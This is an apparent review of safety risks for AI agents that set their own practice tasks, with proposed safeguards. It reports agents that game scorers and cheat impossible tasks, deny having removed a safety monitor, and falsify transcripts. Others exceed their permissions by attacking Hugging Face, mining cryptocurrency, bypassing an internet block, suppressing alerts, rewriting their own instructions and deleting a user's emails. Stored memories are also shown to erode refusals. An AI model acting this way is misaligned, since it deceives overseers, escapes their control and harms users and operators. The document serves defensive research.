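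The reminder for stored memories, which tells the agent to treat its memories only as references and to decide independently, takes far fewer resources. With the reminder, SE-Agent recovered about 28% of its lost refusals and still solved 60% of 50 programming problems, the same as without it. With so few problems, the test could easily miss a small loss of ability. The agent was also still far more likely to write malicious software than it had been with no memory.

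A warning worked better when agents imported code from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked models to turn each project into a tool. Qwen3-235B refused 7.28% of the time without a warning and 69.0% of the time when told to assess the project's safety first. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. But all 371 samples contained malicious code, so a model that refused every project would have scored 100%. An operator would also need to know how many harmless projects the warning causes a model to reject.

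Zhao and colleagues measured a similar drawback in a different remedy, which was to control which memories agents kept as they worked through 50 harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. Memories of carrying out harmful tasks made the agents steadily less safe. Memories of refusing them largely stopped the attack success rate from rising, even when the agents also kept memories of harmful tasks they had carried out. However, agents with refusal memories completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too readily. In the simulated home, agents that kept both kinds of memory fell in between, completing more harmless tasks than agents with refusal memories alone but with weaker protection.

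This suggests that an agent's skill library should store when each skill applies as well as its steps. A note on issuing refunds could list which refunds need approval and which the company forbids. Zhao and colleagues did not test such notes, and someone would have to supply the rules.

Shao and colleagues also recommend testing every update for safety before it goes live, and keeping earlier versions so that an operator can restore one. Their results indicate that each new version should be compared with the original as well as the previous version, because a model that loses one point per round gives only four more unsafe answers on HarmBench each time. Memory needs more frequent checks, because the customer-service agent went from stable to unsafe within ten rounds, after a single refund.

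## Arguments and incident reports on the risk of self-chosen goals

The drop in refusals is a measured effect of learning on particular models. Before language models could write practice tasks, researchers had raised a broader worry that people may be unable to steer a system that keeps inventing new things to do. The argument is plausible but rests mainly on analogy. Recent incidents support it less than they seem to, because in most of them people assigned the task and the agent caused harm while carrying it out.

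### Intentions, incentives and what agents learn to pursue

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) compares two ways of searching for something useful. In directed search, a designer turns the desired result into a score, which a program maximises. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions in which a system keeps producing new things, and hopes some will be valuable.

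A designer's ideal objective can differ from the explicit incentives built into a system, and both can differ from the incentives a learning agent acquires. For example, a designer who wants a clean floor might reward a robot vacuum cleaner for collecting dirt, and the robot might discover that it can puncture its bag and collect the same dirt again. Human hunger shows how an agent's own incentives can differ from the built-in ones. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, and hunger served both when food was scarce, but it now leads many people to overeat.

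Both gaps can also occur in directed search, but Ecoffet and colleagues expect more trouble in open-ended search because the built-in incentive is only a guess about what will eventually lead to the desired result. They compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who can change taxes or rules to discourage a product but can't be sure what companies will make instead.

Voyager's model was frozen, so practice could not give it new incentives through training, although stored programs could still change what the agent did. The argument applies more directly to systems that train the model that proposes tasks, such as Self-play SWE-RL. In such a system, a test that fails at random could earn the reward for difficulty without being useful.

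The evidence from nature is mixed. People bred tame foxes in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But the cane toads people released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations. They also don't regard every departure from a process's objective as a failure, since people can pursue justice or art only because they don't devote themselves entirely to reproduction. A company would probably not want its invoicing agent to depart from its objective in a similar way.

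Designers can also steer more directly with a language model than with evolution. When Smyth and Suglia wanted Voyager to build things, they rewrote the prompt and it proposed buildings. Some proposals may still not be sensible, but this control weakens the comparison with releasing toads.

### Whether an early safety check stays valid

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are more dangerous when they act immediately on their surroundings. In 2024 they described the leading systems, including Voyager, as confined to narrow simulations, but agents such as PAE's have since practised on live websites. Hughes and colleagues also note that open-ended systems are unpredictable by design and often lack a well-defined objective for a designer to correct. They suggest borrowing methods from reinforcement learning that limit risky exploration or penalise an agent for side effects.

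Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They express one of their concerns as a formula. Let R(A) be the harm that an observer expects from an output A, given what the observer knows now, and let ε be the most harm the observer will accept. A safety check fails over time if an earlier output A₁ passes and a later output A₂ does not:

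R(A₁) ≤ ε and R(A₂) > ε

A manager might read an agent's first hundred practice tasks in a spreadsheet program, find them harmless, and let the agent continue alone. If the prompt continues to require novel tasks, the first hundred may be little help in predicting whether the five-thousandth will be harmless.

The formula describes this failure but doesn't show how likely it is. Under the definition Sheth and colleagues use, an open-ended system's outputs must keep getting harder to predict, but they need not become more harmful. For example, a proposer might become unpredictable only in its choice of fonts. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when discussing alignment with human values, where novelty alone doesn't imply that a later output will fail the check.

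They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety unavoidably makes the third worse, but they offer no measurements to support such a strict rule. A faster screening program, for example, might make practice safer without noticeably slowing it or making the tasks less varied. Their more modest advice, to decide openly how much novelty to allow in a particular use, doesn't depend on the rule.

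### Why practice tasks may be easier to control than goals

Much of this argument concerns systems with no fixed purpose. In a loop like Voyager's, the model chooses only practice tasks, and a misguided one ends after a few attempts. The model also writes each task in plain language before the agent acts, so a person or another program can read and reject it. Nobody could review the incentives inside one of Lehman and Stanley's evolved robots this way.

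Some systems already filter the tasks they generate. WebRL discards tasks that its websites can't support, and OMNI-EPIC discards tasks that a model rates as dull. A similar filter could flag tasks that involve payments, deletions or other people's data.

The filter is a good safeguard against a proposer that openly sets a dangerous task. It is weaker when a task sounds harmless but leads to harmful actions, because it checks only the task's description.

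An agent that sets its own practice tasks might choose "Find a feature nobody has used yet." In Minecraft, it might try a loom or brew a potion, and at worst it would lose some materials or die and come back to life. If it practises on the live administration site of an online shop, the order list and the stock page don't qualify, because staff use them every day. It might instead try features that staff may have left alone for good reason, such as a button that deletes old customer accounts, a form that emails every customer, or a setting that turns off fraud checks.

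A novelty criterion makes this worse because it steers the agent away from familiar pages, which are often the safest. The agent opens the email form, types a test message and presses "Send" to find out what happens. The verifier passes the attempt because the agent found an unused feature. If the training method needs eight attempts per task, customers could receive eight messages. A skill library might then save the steps as a successful way to contact customers.

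Rewording the task helps only partly. The proposer could ask the agent to describe an unused feature without activating it, but on an unfamiliar site the agent and the screener may both fail to predict which click activates something. SEAgent's proposer had to learn what a slide editor could do from the agent's use of it. Learning this way is unsafe where a click can have lasting effects.

Wang and colleagues recognised that Voyager's safety depended on its setting. They called Minecraft harmless but wrote that using the method on physical robots would require extra attention and safety constraints put in place by people. They did not mention business software, but the same reasoning applies to any agent whose actions have effects outside a game.

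One tactic from a recent Minecraft experiment would not transfer to real software. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the game's final dragon, and the agents succeeded after 27 hours and 605 deaths. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped to their deaths within six minutes to make the game reset the area, which it does once no players are left there. Human players use the same shortcut, and the instructions allowed any means within the rules. An agent that cleared everyone off a company's shared system to make it restart would interrupt their work.

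### Harm during assigned tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". OpenAI had assigned the evaluation tasks and the agents added the attack as a subgoal, so the case is evidence about unplanned subgoals rather than automatic curricula. METR also reports that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A clearer task description might therefore not have stopped them.

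Many agents in the incident began looking for ways to cheat, usually after being given an impossible task by mistake. Task proposers also write impossible tasks. In the training experiments on websites and business tools, these mostly wasted time, but a more capable and persistent agent might look for another way to get a pass. This is an inference from a single incident, but if it is right, checking that tasks are possible would improve safety as well as save computing time.

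Unrequested actions can also appear during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba's ROME model, while working on tasks chosen for it, tried to reach internal network resources and diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining. The prompts did not request these actions, and the tasks did not require them. The team checked that programming tasks were solvable and that their tests were hard to cheat, but checks on a task can't predict everything an agent will do while attempting it.

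The ROME team learned from firewall alerts, not from its training curves, that its agent was mining cryptocurrency. The team first considered a configuration error or an outside attack, then matched the times of the alerts to the agent's actions. The paper calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect, meaning something the agent did as a step towards its task. That explanation is incomplete, because it is hard to see how mining would help with a programming task.

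Agents can also go wrong on more ordinary work. Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, describes an agent that uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, to get a citation. In October 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reported two cases from internal coding tasks. One agent was instructed not to send messages, interpreted this as covering automatic safety alerts, and suppressed them. The other removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then incorrectly said it had not. OpenAI did not class either case among its most severe and says it has no satisfying explanation yet. A filter that read only the assigned tasks would probably have approved all three tasks.

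Some incidents come closer to self-chosen goals because the agents changed their own instructions. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an agent running on the OpenClaw software scheduled a nightly job that added behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. Chan reports that an unreleased OpenAI model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. An agent in a practice loop that lets it write advice for later use could change its own instructions in a similar way, so an operator should check saved skills as well as proposed tasks.

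These incidents show that assigning a task doesn't make its execution safe, but none of the reports compares assigned tasks with self-chosen ones.

### Practising in a copy with limited permissions

The best protection against the problem in the shop example is to let the agent practise in a copy of the site instead of on the live one. Xue and colleagues took this approach with office programs, and Zhou and colleagues did so with a simulated shop.

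Faldor, Singh and Raileanu ran their Minecraft agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent's actions, and added other limits. The agents' programs could not start other processes or write files, and the researchers could pause or stop the run. Neither a separate observer agent nor the researchers, who reviewed the logs, found a safety incident. This is encouraging, but the researchers report only one run, which had an assigned goal, and no comparison run without the limits. We can't tell which limits mattered, or whether the agents would have caused trouble without any of them.

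A closed environment may also fail to contain an agent. ROME acted outside its intended sandbox, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another. A company should therefore test, before practice begins, whether an agent can reach anything real from the copy.

An agent can learn bad habits even in a secure copy. If each reset undoes every deletion, the agent has no reason to learn that deletions matter. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss the more general problem that agents can fail when they move from a simulation to the real world, and suggest training in a less accurate simulation and testing in a more accurate one. A shop could adapt this by letting the agent practise in a simple copy, then testing it in a fuller one with simulated customers and payment services. During the test, the shop could count the messages, refunds and deletions that would have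 done harm on the live site.

They also propose testing whether a system can discover as many new behaviours as possible without trying a forbidden one, such as crashing a robot into a wall. An equivalent test in office software would score an agent on how many features it learns to use and subtract heavily for each forbidden action it attempts. The result would show how much discovery an operator gives up for caution.

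Permissions matter because an agent can lose an instruction. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent working in a user's mailbox with instructions to confirm before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed it and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. If the mail system had refused deletions, the lost instruction would have mattered much less. The incident shows why a limit in the software is more dependable than an instruction in a prompt, though one case can't show how often agents lose instructions this way.

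*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that an agent's skills and memories can change after someone gives it authority, and argues for recording and limiting what the agent may do. This suggests that an agent that learns a new skill through practice should not automatically get permission to use it on live systems. Permissions only limit the kinds of action an agent can take, though, so an agent that needs to issue refunds can still issue the wrong one.

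### Screening tasks and approving types of task

Screening out invalid tasks helped several agents learn, but those experiments measured performance, so they don't show how well a screener would recognise dangerous tasks.

Small error rates matter when an agent attempts thousands of tasks. Xue and colleagues' training schedule allowed up to 3,600 tasks per program, with eight attempts at each. Suppose 1% of the proposed tasks are risky and a screener catches 95% of those. The screener would miss about two of the 36 risky tasks, and the agent would attempt them about 14 times in total. These rates are invented, but they show why a screener that works well on most tasks can't replace a safe copy.

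People could read the tasks instead, but Ecoffet and colleagues warn that relying on human input can be impossibly expensive. They suggest training a model on human preferences to guide the search, but this would bring back the problem that a proposer can learn to propose whatever the judge scores highly. Sheth and colleagues propose having monitors that are cheap to run check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. This is a research proposal, and they report no error rates for it.

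Approving types of task would take less human time than approving each task. A manager could allow formatting cells and drafting invoices, forbid sending invoices, and require the agent to ask about anything else. This also addresses the worry about the five-thousandth task, because an unfamiliar type would go to a person however many earlier tasks had been harmless. But a proposer told to seek novelty would keep producing unfamiliar types, so the company would have to spend more time on approvals or accept less variety.

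Approval has the same weakness as screening, because it covers only what the agent sets out to do. Most managers would approve copying existing code as a type of task, but OpenAI's agent removed a safety monitor while doing it. Actions with serious effects should therefore get a second check, whatever task led to them.

### Records, and acting on them in time

A record of each proposed task should include its wording, who or what proposed it, the screener's decision and the actions that followed. The ROME team could trace the firewall alerts to particular tool calls because it had logs of both. The Minecraft researchers kept every program and its output, which let them check the agents' claims. They found one case where a program reported a success that had not happened, and the agent responsible corrected the claim two minutes later.

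Such records can take a lot of work to read. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though it describes those agents as often unreliable. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so an operator should keep the records where the practising agent can't change them. A list of 3,600 one-line tasks is much easier to read than the records of 28,800 attempts, but it leaves out the actions in which most of the reported harm occurred.

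Records and alarms also don't stop an agent by themselves. The Berliner Zeitung report *OpenAI-Agent schaltet eigene Überwachung ab* describes an incident in September 2026 in which an agent got around a block on internet access. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and an employee began to investigate three minutes later, but the agent kept running until about two and a half hours after the unauthorised access. An agent practising on a live shop could send many emails in that time, so an alarm for serious actions should pause the agent automatically while someone investigates.

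If a company recorded where each task came from, it could also compare how often self-chosen and human-written tasks of similar difficulty led to forbidden actions. The incident reports don't allow that comparison.
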